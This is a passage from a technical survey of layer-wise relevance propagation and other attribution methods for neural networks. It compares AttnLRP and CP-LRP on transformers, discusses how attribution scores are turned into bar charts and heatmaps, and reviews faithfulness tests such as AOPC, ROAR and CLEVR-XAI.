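AttnLRP's equal split has a flaw that shows up when three numbers are multiplied. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

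In the first calculation, the last step multiplies 6 by 4, so each gets half of 24. The 6 then splits its 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. The second calculation multiplies a different pair first, which gives different scores for the same product. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same scores.

The leave-one-out scores are invariant, but they add up to 72 rather than 24. One could instead treat the product as a single step with three factors. The equal-split rule of Achtibat and colleagues, which they state for any number of factors, would then give each number 8. You and colleagues similarly suggest propagating relevance through larger blocks of a transformer's attention calculation at once, but they haven't tested it.

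One test of whether the problem occurs in trained networks used two small networks that classified handwritten digits with attention but no softmax. Without softmax, multiplying the queries by the keys first gives the same result as multiplying the keys by the values first. The networks shared their weights and differed only in this order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as it must, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. So a method can give equivalent networks identical scores and still approximate leave-one-out poorly.

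Standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so one can't simply reorder them. The experiment shows that the equal split depends on arbitrary details, but it doesn't show how much this distorts the scores of an actual language model.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

For a more realistic comparison, You et al. applied both methods to BERT, an older 12-layer language model, on short (SST) and long (IMDB) film reviews. They masked each token in turn to get its leave-one-out score, then calculated how well each method's scores correlated with the leave-one-out scores. They also ran a deletion test, which measures the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

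| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

You et al. report that CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. Their numbers support this only for the short reviews, and even there AttnLRP's lead in the deletion test is small. On the long reviews, CP-LRP is slightly ahead on both measures.

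Still, the two measures test different things, since ranking tokens by their actual leave-one-out scores gives a smaller deletion gap than either LRP method. A deletion test removes tokens cumulatively, so it also detects the effect of redundant words that leave-one-out misses, such as "brilliant" and "superb" in the same review. A method that gives both words high scores will do well in the deletion test but badly on leave-one-out. The difference is largest on IMDB, but part of it may arise because the deletion test there removed 16 tokens at a time, while the leave-one-out scores were for single tokens.

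The choice of method depends partly on the question. For estimating what would happen if one word were missing, CP-LRP is the better of the two on short reviews, though a correlation of 0.52 is still low. On long reviews, I expect either method to be a poor substitute for leave-one-out scores, and it is better to compute those directly when only a few words need them.

You et al. question the softmax rule for two reasons. First, when all the attention scores are about zero, attention is spread evenly by default, yet LRP still assigns the tokens relevance for it. Second, when the scores are large but similar, the sensitivities at the actual input give little information about the effect of removing one token entirely.

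To locate the errors, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, doing this in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. Replacing it in every layer except the first gave a correlation of 0.52 and a deletion gap of 0.98, which is better than either pure method on the deletion test. Combining the rules may therefore work better than using either alone, much like the composites for image networks.

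The pattern was different on IMDB, where changing the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20 and changing the first seven raised it to 0.30. It is therefore too early to conclude that most of the harm from the softmax rule occurs in the later layers of transformers in general.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Researchers can also test attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, where it is fairly clear which word should matter. Arras and colleagues took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the results of the study are". They attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens, then checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

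| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the logit among the tokens and treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. It was the best method on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components.

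On BERT, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP, the opposite of what You and colleagues found with leave-one-out. The two experiments used different tasks and differently trained versions of BERT, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend one method for all language models.

The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb relied on the subject. This is plausible because the other noun agrees with the wrong verb, but a model might also use other words. Annotation errors also affect the results. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit counted the first subject in the sentence as correct even if it belonged to another verb. When Arras and colleagues corrected this, the method's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale based on the rank of the subject.

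### Relevance for the position of a token

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so transformers encode each token's position separately. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods ignore this and therefore lose some relevance. In some models, the input to the first layer is the sum of a token vector $E$ and a position vector $P$. Each entry's relevance can be divided between them in the usual way:

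$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P + E + \epsilon} R(P + E)$$

Llama and many other models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues give the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. They do this in every layer and add the results to the token's score, counting only positive relevance.

In one test on Llama 2 7B, film reviews were blanked out and their tokens restored in order of relevance, and the error was measured as the output's distance from its original value. Adding position scores to AttnLRP reduced this error by 14.5%, from 7.63 to 6.52. In a second test, which removed tokens instead, the error fell by about 3%. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and by 3% when predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles. The largest gain was on TinyLlama,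 where the error when restoring tokens fell by 39% with the combined method and by 51% with position scores alone. When removing tokens from TinyLlama's input, the combined method did slightly worse than AttnLRP.

Scores for position alone can, surprisingly, compete with AttnLRP, possibly because the rotation's relevance comes from the query and the key. These also contain information about the word itself, so the "position" score may not be only about position. The results also depend on how the scores are added up. Without separate position scores for each layer and the restriction to positive values, three of the four results on Llama 2 (two tests with two measures each) were worse than AttnLRP's. Because of the restriction, the final scores also can't show which tokens counted against the prediction.

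### Finding the components behind a behavior

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron on its way back to the input, so it can also show which parts of a model contributed to an output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for attention heads by stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest.

Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to select single neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicts "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was in layer 17, and the texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures. The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, found with a prompt about children and sugar. The model then wrote that ice bears live in the "sugary treats of the candy store". The two neurons can therefore affect the output in the expected direction, but a few chosen examples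 don't show how often AttnLRP selects neurons that do.

The standard way to test a component's influence is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. This needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching approximates the result by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

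Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$c = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{R}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

In the loan network, $h_1$ has an activation of 3 and an LRP-0 relevance of 6, so its coefficient is 6 / 3 = 2. If its activation were 1 on a second application, patching in that value would have an estimated effect of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. For a component with many neurons, the method adds up these products.

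The approximations were tested on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ben". In the second prompt of each pair, the two people swap roles. The table shows how well each approximation correlated with actual activation patching.

| Model | Feed-forward, attribution patching | Feed-forward, RelP | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP |
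|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP is much better than attribution patching for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2, but the advantage is small on Gemma 2. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, RelP still does better, but it is much less accurate than on the other models. That is a concern because researchers need approximations most for large models.

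Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed only the treatment of normalization, activation functions and gates. They used no special rule for attention, so their results don't show whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is better. The results are consistent with the earlier finding of Ali and colleagues that most of the improvement over plain gradients comes from the normalization rule.

In a second experiment, they looked for the components that make Pythia-70M, a very small language model, choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They worked with features, patterns of activation that a separate network extracts and that are often easier to interpret than neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took roughly 1,500 neurons. The features RelP selected reproduced the behavior about as well as those selected with integrated gradients, which needed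 ten steps for each estimate.

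## How are the scores turned into bar charts and heatmaps?

LRP and related methods return an array of scores. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gets 150,528 of them, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. To turn these scores into a picture, software has to combine and scale them, and it often leaves some out. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that simple ways of doing this may not reflect the scores faithfully and can mislead people who see only the picture.

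### Combining scores that belong together

A heatmap has one colour per pixel, so the software must first merge the three colour scores. The result depends on how it does this. Suppose pixel A has scores of +3, −2 and −1, and pixel B has +1 three times:

| Way of combining | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 |

The sum preserves the total relevance but makes pixel A disappear. The sum of absolute values makes A appear more important than the other pixel, but no longer shows whether either pixel supported the prediction. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a method for making image heatmaps that uses absolute values in this way.

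Text has the same problem on a larger scale. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) used LRP on a network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics and represents each word by 300 numbers. Each number gets a score, and they added up the 300 scores to get one per word. A word's total can therefore be near zero because large positive and negative scores cancel.

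A loan's purpose may take up several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the baseline is the average applicant, the columns with a 0 get scores too. For example, if 30% of applicants want a car loan and the "car" column has a weight of −1, an applicant who wants to buy a television gets (0 − 0.3) × (−1) = +0.3 for "car". Adding up the columns' scores gives a single bar for purpose, which is much easier to read but hides each column's contribution.

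### Scaling and colour

The next step is to fit the scores to a range of colours. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues divide every score by the largest absolute value, so the results lie between −1 and 1. They then colour negative scores blue, zero white and positive scores red.

A single extreme pixel can make the rest of a heatmap hard to read. If one pixel has a score of 100 and the rest are below 1, the rest share the weakest 1% of the colour range. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that sensitivity maps can come out almost entirely black for this reason, and recommends capping scores at the 99th percentile. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that without capping, everything can look about equally important. But the cap hides differences among the highest scores, since about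 500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image all get the strongest colour.

Scaling each image by its own maximum also means that colours can't be compared between images. The strongest pixel always gets the strongest colour, even if its score is a hundredth of the strongest score in another image. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) draws one LRP explanation four times, scaled by its own maximum, its own 99th percentile, the maximum of a set of explanations, and the 99th percentile of that set. The paper recommends the last, which limits the effect of outliers and keeps the images comparable.

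*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains networks that assess depression from video, also scales the scores for a whole clip together and lets 2% of them fall outside the range. Its software can show positive scores, negative scores, both, or absolute values. The published images use absolute values, so a bright region may have raised or lowered the prediction.

Some methods multiply sensitivities by pixel values. According to *SmoothGrad*, a sharp edge in the photograph can then appear in the heatmap even if the sensitivities have no edge there. Some of a heatmap's sharpness may therefore come from the photograph. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* argues against the multiplication because it artificially improves the picture. In gradient times input and LRP-0, however, the multiplication turns sensitivities into contributions,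 so leaving it out would change what the scores measure.

Colour conventions vary as well. Most LRP heatmaps use red for support and blue for opposition, as do the charts in the SHAP software. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that this reverses a common convention for two-sided colour scales. Zero can be white or, as in some LRP plots, black. Readers of a heatmap without a legend therefore can't be sure even which regions mattered.

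### Sorting, cutting and averaging

Bar charts usually sort the inputs by the size of their scores and show only the top few. The loan network illustrates the effect of this selection. Its score of 4 divides into 5, 2 and −3 under LRP-0, and into 2, 2 and 0 under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0.

| Bars for income, years and debt | LRP-0 | Total | Alpha-beta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5, 2, −3 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
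| Divided by the largest bar | 1, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Top two by absolute size | 5, –, −3 | 2 | 2, 2, – | 4 |
| Top two by signed score | 5, 2, – | 7 | 2, 2, – | 4 |
| Absolute values | 5, 2, 3 | 10 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |

Dividing the bars in each chart by that chart's largest bar gives income a bar of 1 in both charts, although its scores were 5 and 2. The bar totals no longer match the loan score or each other, so a reader can't check conservation.

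Keeping only the top two bars is worse for this applicant. If the bars are sorted by absolute size, the LRP-0 chart leaves out years employed, and the two remaining bars add up to half the score. If they are sorted from most positive to most negative, the chart leaves out debt. It then shows the same two inputs as the alpha-beta chart, both positive, so readers can't see that the two rules treat debt differently. An extra bar for "all other inputs" would at least preserve the total.

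Short lists of top-scoring words can make methods look more alike than they are. Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on 1,165 newsgroup posts. The two methods picked the same top word in 81.9% of the posts, but the same top two in only 42.6% and the same top four in 4.0%.

Software often summarizes a whole model by averaging the absolute scores over many cases. Suppose the loan applicant pays off the debt, which changes the LRP-0 scores for income, years employed and debt to 5, 2 and 0. Averaged over the two applications, the bars are 5, 2 and 1.5. This chart doesn't show that debt only ever lowered the score, or that it outweighed years employed in the first application. Averaging signed scores would keep the direction, but an input that raises the score for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half could average to zero.

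Arras and colleagues instead summarize their models by listing the 20 words with the highest individual scores for each topic. A single post can put a word on the list. For a simpler, linear model, "she" appeared on the list for medicine because one medical post used it 18 times.

### Reading the common displays

| Display | Size | Sign | Sum | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverging bar chart | Length of the bar | Side of the zero line | Reader has to add the bars | Usually absent |
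| Waterfall plot | Length of the step | Direction of the step | Final level | Starting level |
| Force plot | Length of the segment | Side of the prediction | Point where the two sides meet | Mark on the axis |
| Coloured text | Strength of the colour | Hue | Absent | Absent |
| Pixel heatmap | Strength of the colour | Hue, unless the scores are absolute | Absent | Absent |

In a diverging bar chart of the loan scores, the bars for income and years extend 5 and 2 units to the right of zero, and the bar for debt extends 3 units to the left. Readers can easily compare the inputs, but the chart may not show the prediction.

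A waterfall plot starts at the baseline and adds one bar at a time, each beginning where the last one ended. For the loan, the level goes from 0 to 5, then to 7, then down to 4. With SHAP, the starting level is usually the model's average prediction. The plot also shows when relevance is missing. With the epsilon rule and ε = 1, the steps would end at 2.53, short of the score of 4. A bar chart of the same scores would not show this gap.

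The intermediate levels are easy to misread, though. The level after income is 5, but the network's output for income alone is 4. The plot adds the scores in an arbitrary order, and the network doesn't compute its output in those steps.

A force plot puts all the bars on one line. Income and years, which raise the prediction, form a block 7 units long, and debt, which lowers it, forms a block 3 units long. The blocks meet at the prediction, 4. In the SHAP version, the positive block lies to the left, from −3 to 4, and the negative block to the right, from 4 to 7. The outer ends, −3 and 7, result from the layout and aren't predictions for other applicants.

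Collaris and colleagues, who also tested how well people read these charts, consider some of the SHAP designs counterintuitive. The waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and the force plot puts positive inputs on the left, while the other charts put them on the right. They instead drew a waterfall plot that runs from top to bottom and a force plot with positive inputs on the right.

### Why a bar is not a percentage point

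The bars are usually in units of the logit. If the loan score is the logit for approval, the probability of approval is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98.2%. Without the debt, the score would be 7, or 99.9%, so the debt bar of −3 lowers this applicant's probability by less than 2 percentage points. For an applicant whose score drops from 1.5 to −1.5, a bar of the same length lowers the probability from 82% to 18%, or by 64 points. In both cases, the bar of −3 divides the odds by about 20.

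With more than two classes, a bar may not even show whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of a class. In the earlier photograph, the logits were 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". Suppose a tower adds 2 to the castle logit and 3 to the church logit. Its bar in the castle chart is positive, but without the tower, the castle's lead over the church would grow from 1.5 to 2.5, so the probability of "castle" would rise, ignoring the other classes.

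Percentage labels add to the confusion because they often show a share of the largest bar or of the total. Designers of a hospital display encountered this problem with their first users.

### Bars for intensive care

Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, designed a screen for software that recommends ventilator settings. The main screen shows the recommendation, the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values. Users can open a second level for more detail, including the importance of each input. The team called this "parameter importance", because clinicians may not know what a feature is in machine learning. They drew three versions:

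- Version A has bars for the seven most important parameters, in order.
- Version B has bars for all parameters, in a list that scrolls.
- Version C is a table of the top seven parameters with a column for each recent recommendation. The cell colours show how the importance of each parameter changed over time.

The team showed the versions to four physicians and four nurses, in separate groups. Both groups could find the parameter with an importance of 80% and knew where to click for more parameters, and both chose version A. The physicians thought version C was useful for research but not for daily work, although it is the only version that shows whether the reasons for a recommendation are stable.

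The clinicians could find the 80% bar, but that didn't tell them what 80% meant. The physicians discussed how to label the axis and suggested leaving the labels out, because they cared more about the differences between bars than about exact values. Without labels, readers would not confuse the values with probabilities, but they also couldn't compare one patient's chart with another's. One physician wrote, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" The nurses mostly found the bars understandable but doubted that they would use them.

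The display was a mockup that used invented data and no particular attribution method. All eight participants came from one hospital, and four had helped with earlier stages of the design, so the results are useful for improving the screen but are weak evidence about clinicians in general.

### Heatmaps of tissue, text and measurements

Medical images often need several heatmaps joined together. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize cancer in small patches of skin, breast and lung tissue. They used LRP to colour evidence for cancer red and evidence against it blue, and laid the colours over a grey copy of the tissue image. The strongest red was on cell nuclei and the material around them.

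Hägele and colleagues scaled whole tiles together to preserve the differences between patches. Scaling each patch separately would have given every patch some strong colour, even those with scores close to zero. They used the maximum of all the heatmaps to make the tiles comparable. For their published pictures, however, they scaled overlapping patches locally. This probably brings out fine detail, but readers can't use the pictures to compare the scores of distant regions.

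The team also compared the heatmaps with a pathologist's labels for individual cells, ignoring negative scores and averaging the relevance around each cell. This gives one number per cell but discards the evidence against cancer. The networks' convolutional layers used the rule with α = 1, β = 0, which can't create negative relevance, so the negative scores (shown in blue) must all originate in the final layer, which limits their meaning.

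For text, Arras and colleagues coloured words red or blue, with more opaque colours for scores that were larger relative to the largest in the document. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted a few meaningful words. The linear model's heatmaps also highlighted words like "the" and "is", and each word had the same colour wherever it appeared, because that model only counts words.

Scores for measurements over time can be shown as colours on the curve itself, so that readers see the measurement and its relevance together, which a separate heatmap doesn't allow. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to identify 57 people by how they walk. They plotted joint angles and forces on the ground as lines coloured by LRP score, with black for zero, hot colours for support and cold colours for opposition.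 For one person, the plot highlighted how the ankle extended just before the foot left the ground.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an adapted relative growth method by MALDI-TOF MS*, instead put the heatmap and the measurements side by side. Their system predicts within two hours whether *E. coli* bacteria are susceptible to the antibiotic levofloxacin. It compares treated and untreated bacteria at four times and in seven ranges of molecular mass, which gives a small neural network 28 inputs. The LRP heatmap is a grid of these 28 values, next to the original mass spectra:

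- For resistant bacteria, the strongest relevance was at 60 minutes in one mass range, where the spectra showed continued growth.
- For intermediate bacteria, it was spread over the first 90 minutes in a slightly wider range.
- For susceptible bacteria, the heatmap was faint almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the network recognizing the absence of a strong response.

The faint colours are weak evidence for the third interpretation, though it may be right. Each input is the treated bacteria's signal divided by the untreated bacteria's signal, so it is close to zero when the antibiotic works. Unless the team rescaled the inputs first, a rule that measures from zero would give these values little relevance even if the network relied on them, just as it would for a black pixel. The team also notes that LRP can't identify the proteins or genes behind the changes in the spectra.

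### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network recognized there. Red pixels around a bird's eye could mean that the network used its colour, its shape or both. Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation (CRP) to distinguish these possibilities. One part of the method locates what is relevant in the image, and the other identifies what the network recognized there.

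For "where", CRP runs LRP backwards but lets relevance through only at selected neurons:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} \, m_k R_k$$

The mask $m_k$ is 1 for the selected neurons in a layer and 0 for the others. In the loan network, selecting $h_1$ gives the inputs scores of 4, 4 and −2, and selecting $h_2$ gives them scores of 1, −2 and −1. Ordinary LRP would add the two sets of scores together.

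In an image network, CRP usually selects a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. It produces a separate heatmap for each channel.

To show what a channel represents, a companion method called relevance maximization searches a set of images for those in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction. It then displays the parts of those images that were relevant to the channel, and the user has to work out what they have in common. For one channel in VGG-16, these parts were patches of fur. An older approach picks the images that activate the channel most, but a channel can be active without helping the prediction. In another network, four channels all responded to buttons. For a photograph of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs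 were mostly reversed.

In a picture of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, ordinary LRP mainly highlighted the head. CRP showed that channels for a red spot and black eyes were relevant in the head, but the most relevant channel responded to the dotted pattern on the body. In a picture of a safe, LRP highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. CRP linked this band to channels that respond to thin white strokes. One of these channels was also relevant in watermarked pictures of whistles, mops and screws, and for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting this channel could therefore also harm correct predictions.

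The preparation for 50,000 images and the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 took about 50 minutes on a fast graphics card, after which explaining a new image took less than a second. Interpreting the result can be harder. In a picture of a koala, several channels highlighted the face, but Achtibat and colleagues couldn't tell what those channels represented. The concept names are the researchers' own descriptions of the example images. In a picture of a cat, the most relevant channel held 5.8% of the total relevance, so showing only the top few channels leaves out most of the explanation.

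Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with 125 people recruited online, 25 for each of five methods. They trained one network to rely on a black border around some images and another to mostly ignore it. Cropping out the border lowered the logit by 31% on average in the first network and 0.3% in the second. Each participant saw 14 explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction, so guessing would be right half the time.

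| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP had by far the highest accuracy but the lowest rating for clarity. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than guessing.

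The study doesn't show which part of CRP helped. Its display included several heatmaps, example images and a short label for each concept. Software suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where necessary. The other groups saw a single heatmap without labels. A label that names the border would make the task much easier, and adding labels to the other displays would test how much of CRP's lead depends on them. Participants knew which flaw to look for, so the results don't show that CRP helps people discover an unknown one.

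## Do the scores reflect what the network computes?

Attribution scores usually can't be checked against known correct values. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Reading the weights doesn't provide correct values either, because when inputs matter only jointly, there is no unique way to divide the credit among them.

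Judging heatmaps by eye is also unreliable. If a heatmap for "horse" highlights a corner of the photograph, the method may be wrong, or the network may rely on that corner. A sensible-looking heatmap can mislead too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a neural network, looks strikingly like the heatmaps of some attribution methods. Researchers have therefore developed tests that don't depend on how a heatmap looks, but each has its own weakness.

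### Deleting inputs in order of relevance

If the scores are right, deleting the most relevant inputs should change the output quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a test for photographs. They divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, fill the most relevant square with random colours, then the second most relevant, and continue for 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. The result is the average drop in the class score:

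$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k deletions and L is the total number of deletions. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better.

In the loan network, LRP-0 ranks income first, then years employed, then debt. Setting them to zero in this order changes the loan score from 4 to −1, then −1, then 0. Counting the starting point, the drops from 4 are 0, 5, 5 and 4, so the AOPC is 3.5, the highest any order can reach. The gamma rule with γ = 1 and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1 rank the inputs in the same order, so they also get 3.5, even though debt scores −1.01 under one and −10.67 under the other. The AOPC depends only on the ranking, so it can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

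Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity and with deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the weights and drops negative values. On 5,040 images from each of three photo collections, LRP had the highest AOPC, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of α = 2, β = 1. Deconvolution came second. On one collection, which differed from the network's training images, sensitivity did worse than a random order.

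The team also counted the smaller compressed file size of LRP's heatmaps in its favor, reasoning that a good heatmap should contain little noise. File size is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a blank heatmap would compress to an even smaller file.

A more serious problem is that deletion produces images unlike any in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such pictures from the start reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information. The deletion tests on language models described earlier have the same problem, since a text with many missing tokens is also unusual.

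### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute scores for every training and test image, delete the highest-scoring pixels from each, and train a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels probably contained information that the original needed.

A test on an artificial dataset shows why retraining can matter. Only four of the dataset's 16 features were informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking put those four last. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly reduced accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75%) were gone and the informative ones began to be deleted.

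On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than deleting pixels at random. (Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU.) VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine the gradients of noisy copies of each photograph, did far better than random.

How the methods treat signs explains a small part of this. A signed ranking puts pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom, as if they mattered least. Squaring the scores, with no other change, moved the three weaker methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better.

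Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they caution that their results for a few methods don't apply to related ones, so ROAR's results are not evidence against LRP in general.

The test itself also has a problem, because the scores explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a dataset contains the same information twice, as x and y, and a network uses only x. A faithful method gives all the relevance to x. But after someone deletes x, the retrained network can learn to use y, so accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful method appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and try to detect it by deleting 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

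*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR linked to how blurry the maps are. This may have affected the original results, since the two successful methods tended to delete whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly redundant, so a network can probably learn to fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't recover a whole object this way.

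### Images with a known answer

Researchers can avoid deletion by constructing images in which they know where the relevant information is. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses 10,000 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", for which only one object matters. The benchmark measures how much of the relevance lies within that object for nearly 40,000 such questions, on which the network was 98% accurate. The second column of the table counts relevance on any object in the scene.

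| Method | Relevance on the right object | Relevance on any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 with $z^B$ in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

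Integrated gradients was as good as LRP at avoiding the background but more often highlighted the wrong object. LRP also did well on complex questions that involve several objects, placing 82% of the relevance on the objects the question singles out.

These figures show each method at its best. The researchers tried many settings and ten ways of merging the colour channels, and kept whichever scored highest on the simple questions. Integrated gradients dropped from 0.71 to 0.27 when the baseline was black instead of an average colour. LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer, so the result supports one configuration of LRP rather than the whole method. The benchmark also requires positive heatmaps, so it can't test whether negative relevance is in the right place.

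Another limitation is that the correct region depends only on the picture and the question, so a program that found the tiny cyan sphere without running the network would get a perfect score. There is some evidence that LRP did more than locate the object, because its score rose to 0.90 for answers where the network's confidence was almost complete. This suggests that the relevance was more spread out when the network's confidence was low.

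*Feature salience*, the 2026 study of watermarked images, keeps the test images the same and varies what the networks have learned. Its networks distinguish cats from dogs, and some of the training images carry a translucent watermark:

- In the first training set, the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helps to predict the class.
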